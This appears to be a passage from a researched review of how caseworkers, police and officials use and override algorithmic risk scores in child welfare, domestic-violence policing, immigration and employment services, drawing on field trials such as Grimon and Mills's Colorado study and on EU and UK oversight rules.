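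Alur and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation. They randomly swap the expert's two predictions within each pair, repeat this many times, and count how often the swapped predictions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones. They applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors seemed to use information that a standard scoring tool lacked, even though the tool was arguably more accurate than they were.

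Those two findings are compatible because a person can know something that isn't in the data and still give the recorded facts the wrong weight. For example, a counsellor may notice that a jobseeker is discouraged but give too little weight to age. In that case, the agency might do better to add the counsellor's observation to the model, as Fribourg's employment service did, than to rely on the counsellor or the model alone.

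The test is harder to use with a large model, because hardly any two people match on several hundred factors. The agency has to pair people who are only similar, so the worker may be responding to a small difference that is already in the data. Pairing people with the same score is easier, but it only tests whether the worker adds something to the score, and a better model might have found the same thing in the same records.

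Selective labels can also make the test misleading in child protection. If a team screens in one child and screens out another with identical records, the county is much more likely to remove the first child because it investigates that family. The team would appear to have special knowledge even if it had chosen at random. Hospital records would be a safer outcome measure here too. In employment services, help that worked would bias the test in the opposite direction.

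### Discretion as a limited budget

Workers may sometimes follow advice they doubt because an override takes time, uses up a scarce place or attracts a manager's attention. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this as a budgeting problem in which a worker has a fixed number of overrides for a given period. In each case, the worker sees how much an override would improve the outcome and must either use one or save it.

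The best policy is to override when

gain today ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where τ is the number of decisions left, including today's, k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total benefit the worker can expect from the remaining decisions. The right-hand side is therefore the value of saving an override for later.

In an invented example, a worker has one override and two cases left. Half of all cases would gain nothing from an override, and the others would gain either 2 or 10 points, with equal probability. Saving the override for the last case has an expected gain of 3 points, which is half of the 6-point average of 2 and 10. The worker should use the override on the first case if the gain is 10 and save it if the gain is 2. If the possible gains were 5 and 7 instead, the expected gain from waiting would still be 3, so the worker should use the override on the first case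 if it would gain either amount.

Multiplying all the gains by 100 would not change these choices, because the value of waiting would rise by the same proportion. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for many common distributions of gains. The choices depend on the distribution's shape. It makes sense to wait when a few cases have enormous gains, and to override early and routinely when most gains are similar.

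The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offered more support but was scarce. The caseworkers had no risk score to override, so the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to 34 facts about each household and counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

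The odds of an override were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 44 percent). If caseworkers departed from the tree in 20 percent of placements on an ordinary weekday, they would do so in about 24 percent on a Monday. Overrides were also more common in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in most later months. Compared with October, the odds were 41 percent lower in December and 29 percent lower in June.

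The availability of places also mattered. Caseworkers sometimes put a household in emergency shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. The odds of this were 19 percent lower when the number of people leaving transitional housing the week before was one standard deviation higher. This fits the idea that an override is easier when there is room, but it also fits many simpler explanations based on scarcity.

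The model predicts this calendar pattern when gains are fairly similar, but the researchers present it only as a description. The kind of case could also explain it, because households that wait through the weekend may be in greater difficulty by Monday and fit the usual pattern less well. A larger number of cases on Mondays cannot explain it, because the researchers measured the share of placements that were overrides. Some "overrides" may also be ordinary decisions that a simple tree failed to predict.

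None of this shows whether Monday's overrides were better or worse than Thursday's, because the researchers did not observe the gains. Caseworkers might use their discretion early on cases that need it, or use it carelessly and have none left for a more serious case later. An agency would have to compare the outcomes of similar households placed on different days to find out. It should also be cautious about treating agreement as approval, since a caseworker who follows a rule late in the year may still think it is wrong.

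## Workplace rules and legal duties around the score

An agency's rules largely determine how much time, effort or supervisor goodwill a worker gives up to override a score. A team in Douglas County could screen out a child with a score of 19 without asking anyone first, although a supervisor could overturn the decision in a later review. Under Allegheny County's high-risk protocol, a call worker needed a supervisor's approval beforehand. The two counties have different models, but their workers' freedom to override a score would still differ if they shared one.

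### When the team sees the score

Douglas County told its teams to finish their first discussion and reach an assessment before opening the score, then factor the score into the final decision. Teams in the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial already knew the score when they began their discussion.

A team that sees a score of 19 at the start of a meeting may interpret everything it hears afterwards as a sign of danger. If the score comes at the end, the team has already settled on an answer, and somebody has to reopen the case in front of colleagues. In Douglas County's recorded meetings, high scores changed only two decisions. Teams there saw the scores late, which may have contributed, although they also had their own objections to the scores.

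The trial county let its teams skip the tool, while Douglas County instructed its teams to use it. Eiermann and colleagues describe a possible result of such instructions, symbolic compliance, in which officials who find a tool unhelpful open it as required but decide as they would have anyway.

Some families in Douglas County also fell outside the rule by accident. The software ran once a day, at the close of business, and did not score reports that arrived after 5 pm, even the next day. Teams decided on those reports without a score, though they still guessed what it would have been. The county has since updated the tool, and its teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic, so Eiermann and colleagues caution that current practice may differ from what they recorded.

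### Defaults and who can set them aside

A default is the action that follows from a score unless someone intervenes. Allegheny's high-risk protocol is a strong default as written, but staff seem to have been willing to override its predecessor, the "mandatory screen-in" label. Workers and their supervisors set aside about one label in three while the county's scores were faulty in 2016 and 2017. The county has replaced that version of the tool, but it still had a screening model in 2024.

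Spain's police have a default that covers every case in VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The 2024 statistics from Spain's equality ministry (Ministerio de Igualdad) list five risk levels, from "not detected" to "extreme". Each level comes with a set of police measures, so an officer who accepts the level also accepts the amount of protection.

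Officers can raise the risk level manually. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* cites a 2014 study that found they kept the computed result in 95 percent of cases. Years later, officials gave the same figure in a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and said police are trained to overrule the system when the evidence warrants it. That training does not seem to have made officers overrule it more often.

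The newspaper also found that in a judicial review of 98 homicides, VioGén had rated 55 of the women (56 percent) as being at negligible or low risk. This doesn't prove that the system ranks women badly. If, hypothetically, 80 percent of all the women assessed were at those two levels, their risk of being killed would be about a third of the risk at the higher levels. But the deaths show how serious an officer's decision to accept a low level can be, because that level brings lighter protective measures. About 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those at low risk reported being harmed again.

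Spain has since changed the default. In January 2025, the interior ministry introduced a new police protocol, set out in *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). The new model, VioGén 2, has no "not detected" level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta. If women who would have been at that level now count as low risk, they get at least the low-risk measures without an officer having to override the score. That may help them more than reminding officers again that they can disagree with the score.

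The system is also spreading to more police forces. Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, has published agreements to bring in Andalusia's regional units (*Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025, de la Secretaría General Técnica*, 2025) and Valencia's local police (*Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y el Ayuntamiento*, 2026).

### Reasons for disagreeing

*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes how Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019. The software took the answers to eight of its 24 questions from existing records, and the counsellor chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. A hidden formula gave each answer 0 to 8 points and recommended a profile. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help. People in profile III did not have to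 look for work but lost access to the regular programmes. In early 2018, HIIG, a German internet research institute, reported that a third of Poland's unemployed were in profile III.

Counsellors made the final decision, but had to justify it in writing only if they departed from the computer's recommendation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in some early statistics, counsellors overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur cite research that found a correction rate below 4 percent.

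The UK's Home Office has a similar rule for IPIC ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases"), a tool that recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. Recommendations can concern deportation or the conditions of immigration bail. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that IPIC saves staff from searching for the next suitable case. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain a rejected recommendation but not an accepted one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

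Privacy International argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting the computer's result, though it gives no figures on how often they accept. An invented example shows how this could happen. A counsellor values a correct decision at 10 points and a wrong one at zero. To override the result she must write a justification, and she counts that effort as a loss of 2 points. She thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the result is wrong and that the only alternative is right. Overriding is worth 0.55 × 10 − 2 = 3.5 points to her and accepting is worth 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, so she accepts a result she believes is probably wrong.

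In general, she overrides only when

p > 1/2 + c / 2g,

where p is the chance that the result is wrong, c is the cost of the justification and g is the value of a correct decision. Here she has to be more than 60 percent sure. If fear of a supervisor raises the cost to 6 points, she has to be more than 80 percent sure. If she has to give reasons whichever way she decides, the cost is the same on both sides and the threshold returns to 50 percent.

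Requiring reasons for every decision would take up time that many workers don't have, and the reasons may become generic. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that immigration lawyers in Canada objected to standard refusal templates and generic reasoning in decisions made with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses visa files for officers. An agency could instead require reasons for all overrides and for a random sample of agreements. This would only partly remove the incentive to agree with the score to avoid writing reasons, but it would let managers see whether workers who agree have thought about the case.

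A rule that workers must justify disagreeing with the score can also hide disagreement. Some Polish counsellors influenced the result through the answers they entered, much as caseworkers in Wisconsin did with their assessment form. They then had nothing to justify, and their cases appeared in the statistics as agreement.

It was also hard for counsellors to write a good justification because the ministry kept the formula secret. It even advised them to hide the questionnaire from jobseekers, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. A list showing how much each factor added to a person's score would have helped only partly, because it would not have told counsellors that the boundary between profiles followed from a decision about how to distribute funds. Internal documents that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained show that officials had tuned the formula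 to put about 20, 60 and 20 percent of people in profiles I, II and III. Officials later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 percent, which they expected to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling scheme in 2018 on the narrow ground that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified the personal data involved. Profiling ended in June 2019, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*. By then, 44 percent of job centres had said in a government evaluation that it was useless in their daily work.

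### Reviewing and counting overrides

Agencies often count overrides because the number is easy to collect. The figures from these three systems suggest caution in reading it.

| System | What a worker needed to depart from the result | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | A written justification | Just under 1% in early statistics, below 4% in later research |
| VioGén | A manual increase in the risk level | About 5% |
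| Allegheny's "mandatory" label | A supervisor's approval | About 34% |

Allegheny had the most demanding procedure and by far the most departures. Its departure figure is high partly because it covers only reports with very high scores, where the label often conflicted with a weak allegation. The Polish and Spanish figures cover all results, including the many that workers would have reached by themselves. To compare the rules fairly, we would need to know how often workers disagreed with the result before deciding whether to follow it.

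Workers may feel safer when a supervisor approves an override in advance, even though this looks stricter. An Allegheny supervisor who approves an override shares responsibility for it from the start, while a Polish counsellor acted alone and worried about who might question the decision later.

If supervisors question decisions to screen out high-scoring children but never decisions to investigate low-scoring families, investigating becomes the safe choice for workers. Some workers in Douglas County feared that a supervisor would reverse a decision to screen out a high-scoring child. Los Angeles County reviewed the other kind of override, low-scoring reports that the hotline had screened in. An agency that wants to learn from overrides should count both kinds and record the reasons. It also needs to find out how the cases ended, since a low override rate may mean that the scores are good,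 that workers are tired or that inputs were altered.

### Training

Every member of Douglas County's screening teams took a mandatory three-hour course. It explained where the data came from, that the score left out the current report, and that the score did not require any particular decision. It did not cover the technical details. Usually one person in the room could explain what the scores meant. One worker compared the training materials to papers in graduate school, where students read only the introduction, results and discussion.

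The course gave workers the right facts, with one simplification, as a few of the candidate factors did concern the current report. But the workers' mistaken guesses in the recorded meetings suggest that they didn't retain those facts.

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes training built on practice. The researchers define "critical use" as the ability to weigh a prediction against what the worker knows from information outside the model. They tested the idea in an online experiment in which people practised child maltreatment screening with a score. With practice, novices began to disagree with the score in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers, and their explanations drew on the written account of the case, which the model had not used.

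This is encouraging because newer workers tend to follow scores more closely than senior ones. But experienced workers can be wrong, so resembling them is an imperfect measure of success. The experiment also lacked the pressures of a real office, where a worker may see a good reason to disagree with the score but follow it anyway to avoid the paperwork.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

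Many laws assume that a worker who can override an algorithm will protect people from its mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including material on the Allegheny tool. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others go further. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only with "meaningful human review".

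Green argues that oversight policies require something that the great majority of research finds people cannot do reliably. He considers these policies worse than useless because they make a faulty tool look acceptable. An agency can adopt the tool on the grounds that a worker will catch its errors, then blame the worker when one gets through. Poland's counsellors fit this description well, since they had formal control over the result, but the formula was hidden and they had too little time to use that control.

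He proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves workers' decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. He does not conclude that governments should ban algorithms or let them decide alone. Michigan's MiDAS system, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud, offers some support for settling these questions in advance. Dedyaev notes that a single administrative decision switched the system on, while reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

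The main evidence against Green comes from Allegheny County, where workers often screened in families whose scores were wrongly low. People can therefore limit the damage from a faulty tool, at least when they have the family's records and the caller's account. But the episode also supports Green, because the fault lasted for more than a year even though workers made better decisions in individual cases. Finding out that a database has been returning zeros is a different job from overseeing one decision, and it belongs to the institution.

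Earlier research mostly attributed over-reliance on computers to the limits of human attention and reasoning. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of frontline oversight in Poland, adds four influences that an agency or government can change: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If that is right, poor oversight is partly a result of poor working conditions. An agency would still have to show that its own conditions are good enough, which is close to what Green asks for.

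### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. An agency might try to avoid this by having a worker approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A job centre that accepted 99 percent of computed profiles could face the same argument.

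The boundary is still unclear. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority's guide to the question, quotes a comment that court precedents are scarce. It therefore draws on scientific literature and the experience of the authority's own staff as well as on law.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what workers need. Four of its articles bear directly on risk scores that the Act classes as high-risk:

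| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer | A system clear enough for the agency to interpret and use its output properly, with instructions on its accuracy, limits and oversight |
| 14 | The developer | A design that lets overseers understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system |
| 26 | The agency | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and notice to people when the system helps to make decisions about them |
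| 86 | The agency | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, for a person who asks and whom the decision seriously affects |

These duties would leave some questions about workplace rules open. Under Article 13, the agency receives information, but it still has to pass it on to the counsellor or officer who sees the score. Article 26 requires that the people overseeing the system have the authority to do so, but it doesn't specify whether an agency may demand reasons only from those who disagree with the score. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the law should also require continuous checks on whether human control works, because ineffective oversight could leave the people affected worse off.

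Article 86 may turn out to be the most useful for workers as well as for the people they assess. An agency can't explain the score's role in a decision unless it knows what that role was. A team that records its view before and after seeing the score can describe that role without having to guess from the final decision alone.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which appears to cover VioGén. It also includes systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services. Poland's profiling affected access to such services, but the Act might not have covered it, because officials set its points by hand and the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

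Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but agencies now have more time to prepare. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

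### Disclosure rules in Britain and Canada

Britain has a narrower rule, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, unless an exemption applies. The template has fields for how staff use the output, what training they need, and how people can appeal. A worker or union would find in a completed record much of what Polish counsellors never learned, although the standard does not itself give anyone the right to an explanation of a particular decision.

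Privacy International has urged the Home Office to publish information about its algorithms and pointed to the standard as a ready-made template. In *Home Office* (2024), the ICO decided that the department could withhold some details of IPIC's rules to protect the operation of immigration controls. In August 2025, Privacy International formally complained to the ICO about the department's recommendation tools (*ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025).

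In Canada, a federal agency must answer a questionnaire about a planned system. The answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls under, and that level determines the safeguards the agency must apply. The immigration department published its assessment of a tool that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. Das and colleagues compared the assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that people still relied on one another's experiences to work out how officials had reached a decision.

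## Field trials of giving workers a score

Disclosure rules can make an agency explain its score, but they can't show whether the score improves workers' decisions. Researchers have tested this by comparing cases in which workers could see a score with similar cases in which they could not. Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado is the most thorough of these comparisons and the only one to use hospital records to track what happened to the children.

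### The Colorado trial

For 17 months from November 2020, the trial county's software showed teams the scores of some families, chosen at random, and withheld the scores of the others. A household joined a group when it was first reported and stayed there if it was reported again. Because many of the children's households changed, the software assigned each mother to a group and put her children in the same one. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

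Teams followed the same routine for both groups. When a family's scores were hidden, someone still looked the family up and usually wrote "No Score" in the notes. When scores were available, they appeared in the notes for at least 73 percent of decisions. The comparison includes families whose scores the team never opened, so it measures the effect of making a score available, which an agency controls.

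Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index built from the state's hospital records, including emergency room visits. The index averages five counts for each child: urgent visits, injuries, visits that routine care could have prevented, intentional injuries, and diagnoses of maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the first report in the trial, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

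Children in the group without scores had an average of 0.21 hospital visits for injuries, and those in the group with scores had 0.06 fewer, or 29 percent fewer. That is six fewer visits per hundred children. Grimon and Mills describe the difference as six percentage points, which is less exact because one child can have several visits. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one to 11 fewer visits per hundred children, or 6 to 51 percent fewer.

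The overall index fell by 0.061 standard deviations. All five counts fell, but only the drop in injuries was significant at the 5 percent level. Maltreatment diagnoses, the most direct evidence of abuse or neglect, barely changed, but they were so rare that the trial was unlikely to detect a difference. Visits for cancer and Covid did not change, and the total number of hospital visits did not fall significantly. This makes it less likely that the counts fell because families with scores were avoiding hospitals for fear of another report.

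Teams with access to scores seem to have investigated different children, but they did not investigate more of the high-scoring ones. The scores also did not change the share of reports that teams screened in. Among children whom teams screened out at the first report, later harm was 0.074 standard deviations lower when the team had access to scores (p < 0.10). Nobody investigated these children at that point, so teams with scores had probably picked safer children to screen out. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children screened in by teams with scores, compared with 6 percent for teams without scores.

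### How a score can help when nobody follows it

Grimon and Mills propose that the score let the team give more attention to the current allegation, which the model did not include. Piecing together a family's past from scattered records takes time and effort, and the score condensed those records into one number.

The teams' notes give this some support. With scores available, teams were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". They were 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). But the researchers chose these groups of words to fit their theory, after finding no pattern with two standard methods of text analysis. They registered the trial before they knew they would get the notes, so their original plan did not limit which words they could count.

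The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases. For about half of the children, the notes contained a sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear". Access to scores lowered the harm index by about 0.135 standard deviations for these children and had no measurable benefit for the rest. The pattern was similar for reports that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. Both measures of difficulty come from the meeting, so the score could have affected which cases counted as difficult, though such cases were equally common in the two groups.

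A simple model shows how better information could change decisions without changing their number. It treats the team's impression of a child as a signal of the child's true risk, blurred by random noise. A sensible team does not take the impression at face value. It estimates

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average + γ × signal,

where the average is the mean risk of all reported children and γ (gamma) is how far the team can trust its signal:

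γ = variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of the noise).

Suppose the average risk is 5, the team's signal for one child is 9, and the variance of true risk is 4. If the noise variance is also 4, γ is 4/8 = 1/2, and the team's estimate is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 9 = 7. If the score halves the noise variance to 2, γ rises to 4/6 = 2/3, and the estimate becomes 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 9 = 7.67. For a child with a signal of 1, the same change lowers the estimate from 3 to 2.33. The two children's estimates are now further apart, so the team may investigate a different child while making the same number of visits.

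The gain is larger in groups whose members differ more in true risk. In the example, the average squared error of the team's estimates falls from 2 to 1.33 when the variance of true risk is 4, and from 2.77 to 1.64 when it is 9. Grimon and Mills use this to explain why harm fell most among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls. The gaps between these groups and other children narrowed by an estimated 50 to 80 percent. None of the four reductions was statistically significant alone, but a joint test strongly rejected the hypothesis that none of the gaps had changed.

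In the model, workers who overestimate a group's average also overestimate each child in the group. If they believe the average is 7 when it is 5, they overestimate every child by one point when γ is one half, and by 0.67 points when γ is two thirds. Workers may have made this mistake about Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child than another child, whereas teams with access screened in both at similar rates. The gap shrank so much that Grimon and Mills suspect the score also changed workers' beliefs about the average. However, the comparison includes very few Black children, with only 23 in the smallest group.

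All of this assumes that the score reduces noise and that the team weighs its information correctly, without counting the family's history twice.

### Reasons for caution about the Colorado result

The hospital results come from the 3,431 children first reported in the trial's first year, a subsample the researchers had not specified in advance. The choice was sensible because later children had only a few months of hospital data, and the county began showing scores for everyone when the trial ended, which made the comparison less clear. The main result also held when the researchers included all the children. Still, choosing a sample after the data arrive gives researchers more freedom to reach a positive result, which is a reason for some caution.

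A small number of children also account for much of the effect. About 1.6 percent of the group without scores fell in the worst one percent of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with about 0.5 percent of the group with scores. If the groups were equal in size, that is roughly 27 children against nine. Harm in this one percent ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the average, so a few extreme cases can move the mean. The result held when the researchers replaced the counts with yes-or-no measures, which limit the influence of extreme cases.

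If the whole improvement came from investigating different children, a single visit would also have to be very effective. Teams chose to investigate about 31 percent of the hospital sample, so each investigation would need to have prevented about 0.2 standard deviations more harm, on average, than it would have without the score (0.061 divided by 0.31). For comparison, children removed to foster care during the trial had a harm index only 0.34 standard deviations higher than other children. Part of the gain may have come from later decisions, because the average child was reported about twice and kept the same status each time.

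The trial also had practical problems. The software scored 6,852 children for the first time during the trial, and the analysis excludes about a third of them. Most were excluded for routine reasons, such as having siblings already in the trial, but several hundred were excluded because the software had assigned them to a group more than once or overwritten their original group. An earlier draft included 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool, and in that sample access to scores seemed to slightly weaken the link between a high score and an investigation.

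The Centre for Social Data Analytics, led by Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool and supplied the scores and random assignments. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, economists at Stockholm University and the University of Notre Dame, did the evaluation with funding from a Princeton research centre. But the trial was part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan led with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, so it was not fully independent of the developers.

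Grimon and Mills estimate the lifetime benefit to the children in the trial at about $5 million, compared with costs of about $280,000 over two years. The estimate assumes that each of roughly 20 children kept out of the worst one percent was spared maltreatment, and values this at $250,000 per child. If the effect is real, the tool could pay for itself even if it spared far fewer children.

### Two other counties with a similar tool

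In *Does Access to an Algorithmic Decision-Making Tool Change ...* (2022), Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the tool that the same centre had built for Douglas County. Grimon and Mills explain that the trial randomised teams by day. A family reported in March and again in June could therefore have a score at one meeting and none at the next. This design works well for testing the effect on a single decision, but less well for measuring what happens to a child over several months, because the same child can end up in both groups.

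In the filmed meetings in Douglas County, a high score changed only two decisions, which suggests that any effect on decisions there would be hard to detect. Grimon and Mills cite the Douglas County trial when they discuss workers who replace one kind of intervention with another, but they did not find this in the county they studied.

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western county that introduced its tool in December 2021. The tool appears to be the Douglas County model, since both use the same number of factors and were trained on the same number of records. Vaithianathan's centre built the Douglas County model. The other evaluator, Amit Haim, is at Tel Aviv University.

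Only morning teams could see the score in this county, so the afternoon teams serve as a comparison group. Mornings and afternoons may also differ for reasons other than the score, which researchers usually handle with a method called difference-in-differences. If the morning teams' screen-in rate had been five percentage points higher than the afternoon teams' before the tool arrived and two points higher afterwards, the tool's estimated effect would be minus three points.

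Haim and Vaithianathan present their study as this kind of analysis, using about 130,000 records of children named in reports from 2020 to 2023. But they acknowledge that they couldn't separate morning from afternoon meetings before the tool arrived because the timestamps were unreliable. Their main estimates use 6,845 records and adjust for the supervisor, the date and the type of report. Those adjustments can't remove differences between morning and afternoon cases that weren't recorded.

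The estimated effects are modest. After all adjustments, using the tool lowered the chance that a report was screened in by about nine percentage points for low-risk and medium-risk reports, and by two points for very-low-risk and very-high-risk ones. The evidence that the effect was larger for low-risk and medium-risk reports than for very-low-risk ones is weak (p < 0.10).

Other results are inconsistent. In the records used for the main estimates, the raw screen-in rate was six points lower when teams used the tool. Across all 12,243 records from after the launch, it was seven points higher. In one comparison, fewer children were reported again within two years when teams had used the tool, but in another, more were.

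Haim and Vaithianathan also conclude that the tool moved some low-risk families from formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. But their most fully adjusted estimates show the opposite for the lowest-risk group, whose chance of a formal investigation rose by about six percentage points while their chance of the less intrusive assessment fell by eight. The study is a weak basis for conclusions beyond its general finding that the tool changed decisions only a little.

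The effects also faded, even though recorded use of the tool increased. Teams may have learned what they could from the score, or they may have kept opening it but stopped paying attention to it. The predictions may also have become less accurate. In the Colorado trial, researchers compared children referred early, midway and late and found no sign of fading, but each group was small.

The western county's screen showed a coloured risk category next to the score, which allowed a separate test of the display. Two children with nearly identical predicted risks can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, one shown in orange and the other in red. Reports just inside the red zone were screened in and formally investigated more often than those just outside it. At most other boundaries, the colour made no difference. At the lowest one, moving up a category was unexpectedly associated with less screening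 in. The red result suggests that workers can read a colour as advice even when managers have attached no recommendation to it.

### Before and after in Allegheny

Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and their colleagues built Allegheny County's tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (2019), by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, compares decisions before and after the tool's launch. The county published the evaluation, and Grimon and Mills describe it as independent. Rittenhouse conducted a later study with Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

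According to Grimon and Mills, both evaluations found smaller racial disparities in the agency's interventions once workers had the tool, but the results for children's welfare were less clear. Haim and Vaithianathan add that the later study also found smaller racial disparities in the opening of cases.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial because other changes around the launch, such as new managers or a different mix of callers, can look like effects of the tool. After Allegheny's launch, many scores were wrong until the end of 2017, so a comparison that includes those months partly measures the effect of a faulty tool.

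Haim and Vaithianathan also describe two studies of scores used after an agency has decided to investigate. One compared counties within a single state and found that investigations of poorer families rose in some counties and disparities fell in others. The other covered 121 counties and found no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, but it did find smaller racial gaps and possibly more intervention in low-income families.

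### Would a fixed rule have done better?

Haim and Vaithianathan found that a rule based on the score would have predicted removals better than the western county's teams did. They suggest that agencies consider screening in every report rated high or very high unless the team gives reasons for an override. After the launch, about 35 percent of the children's records fell into those two categories.

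The comparison favours the model, which was trained to predict removal. The comparison also has the problem of selective labels. Grimon and Mills made a fairer comparison by asking how harm recorded in hospitals would have changed under a rule that screened in the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, about the same share as the teams screened in.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a child under a different decision, so the researchers made assumptions that favoured the rule. If workers had investigated a child and the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit. Even so, teams with access to the score did slightly better than the rule for any realistic size of benefit, although the difference could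 easily be due to chance. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own.

A narrower rule, requiring an investigation for every child who scored 20, would have raised the number of investigations by a fifth for a modest gain beyond what the tool achieved. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and whom teams screened out went on to have harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, which suggests that teams were missing some children in serious danger. With the tool, the figure was 0.44 standard deviations lower (p = 0.07), so teams had already removed most of the problem.

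### Employment services in Switzerland

Arni and Körtner's trial in the canton of Fribourg shows that a score can change workers' behaviour in an unintended direction. The trial covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014. Caseworkers first recorded how long they expected each person to be out of work. For a random half of the jobseekers, the screen then showed the model's prediction on a coloured "barometer". Arni had earlier co-written a report on the pilot project and its models, so this evaluation was not wholly separate from the tool's development either.

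The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but caseworkers gave more attention to people who were predicted to be unemployed only briefly. When the model predicted 90 days or fewer, showing caseworkers the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about six percentage points. These jobseekers were also about seven points more likely to have found work within three months. After a year, there was no longer clear evidence that they had gained more than anyone else, but their later earnings were no lower, so they had not just taken worse jobs. People with predictions above 180 days, whom the canton had meant to help, got no more meetings and left unemployment no faster.

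Arni and Körtner explain this through caseworkers' reputations. When a person stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor usually can't tell whether the case was hard or the caseworker did too little. If the prediction was for a short search, the caseworker can't blame a hard case. Suppose a caseworker expects a jobseeker to need 100 days without extra help. If the prediction is 80 days, the caseworker has to shorten the search by a fifth to avoid looking bad, and if it is 50 days, by half. A prediction of 200 days creates no pressure.

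In this account, extra effort is most worthwhile when the target is demanding but within reach, so a short predicted time to exit should have the most effect when the caseworker also expects a quick exit. In those cases, showing the prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not give extra meetings to people they expected to leave soon, which is evidence against a general preference for easy cases.

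The explanation depends on supervisors seeing the predictions and judging caseworkers by them. This is an assumption of the model, and the experiment did not test it. A simpler possibility is that a second opinion made caseworkers confident enough to push for an early success.

The predictions were also very poor. They explained less than one percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3 percent. People with short predictions were therefore hardly easier to place than anyone else, and probably found work sooner because of the extra attention. This makes the result more worrying, since caseworkers redirected their time in response to almost worthless predictions.

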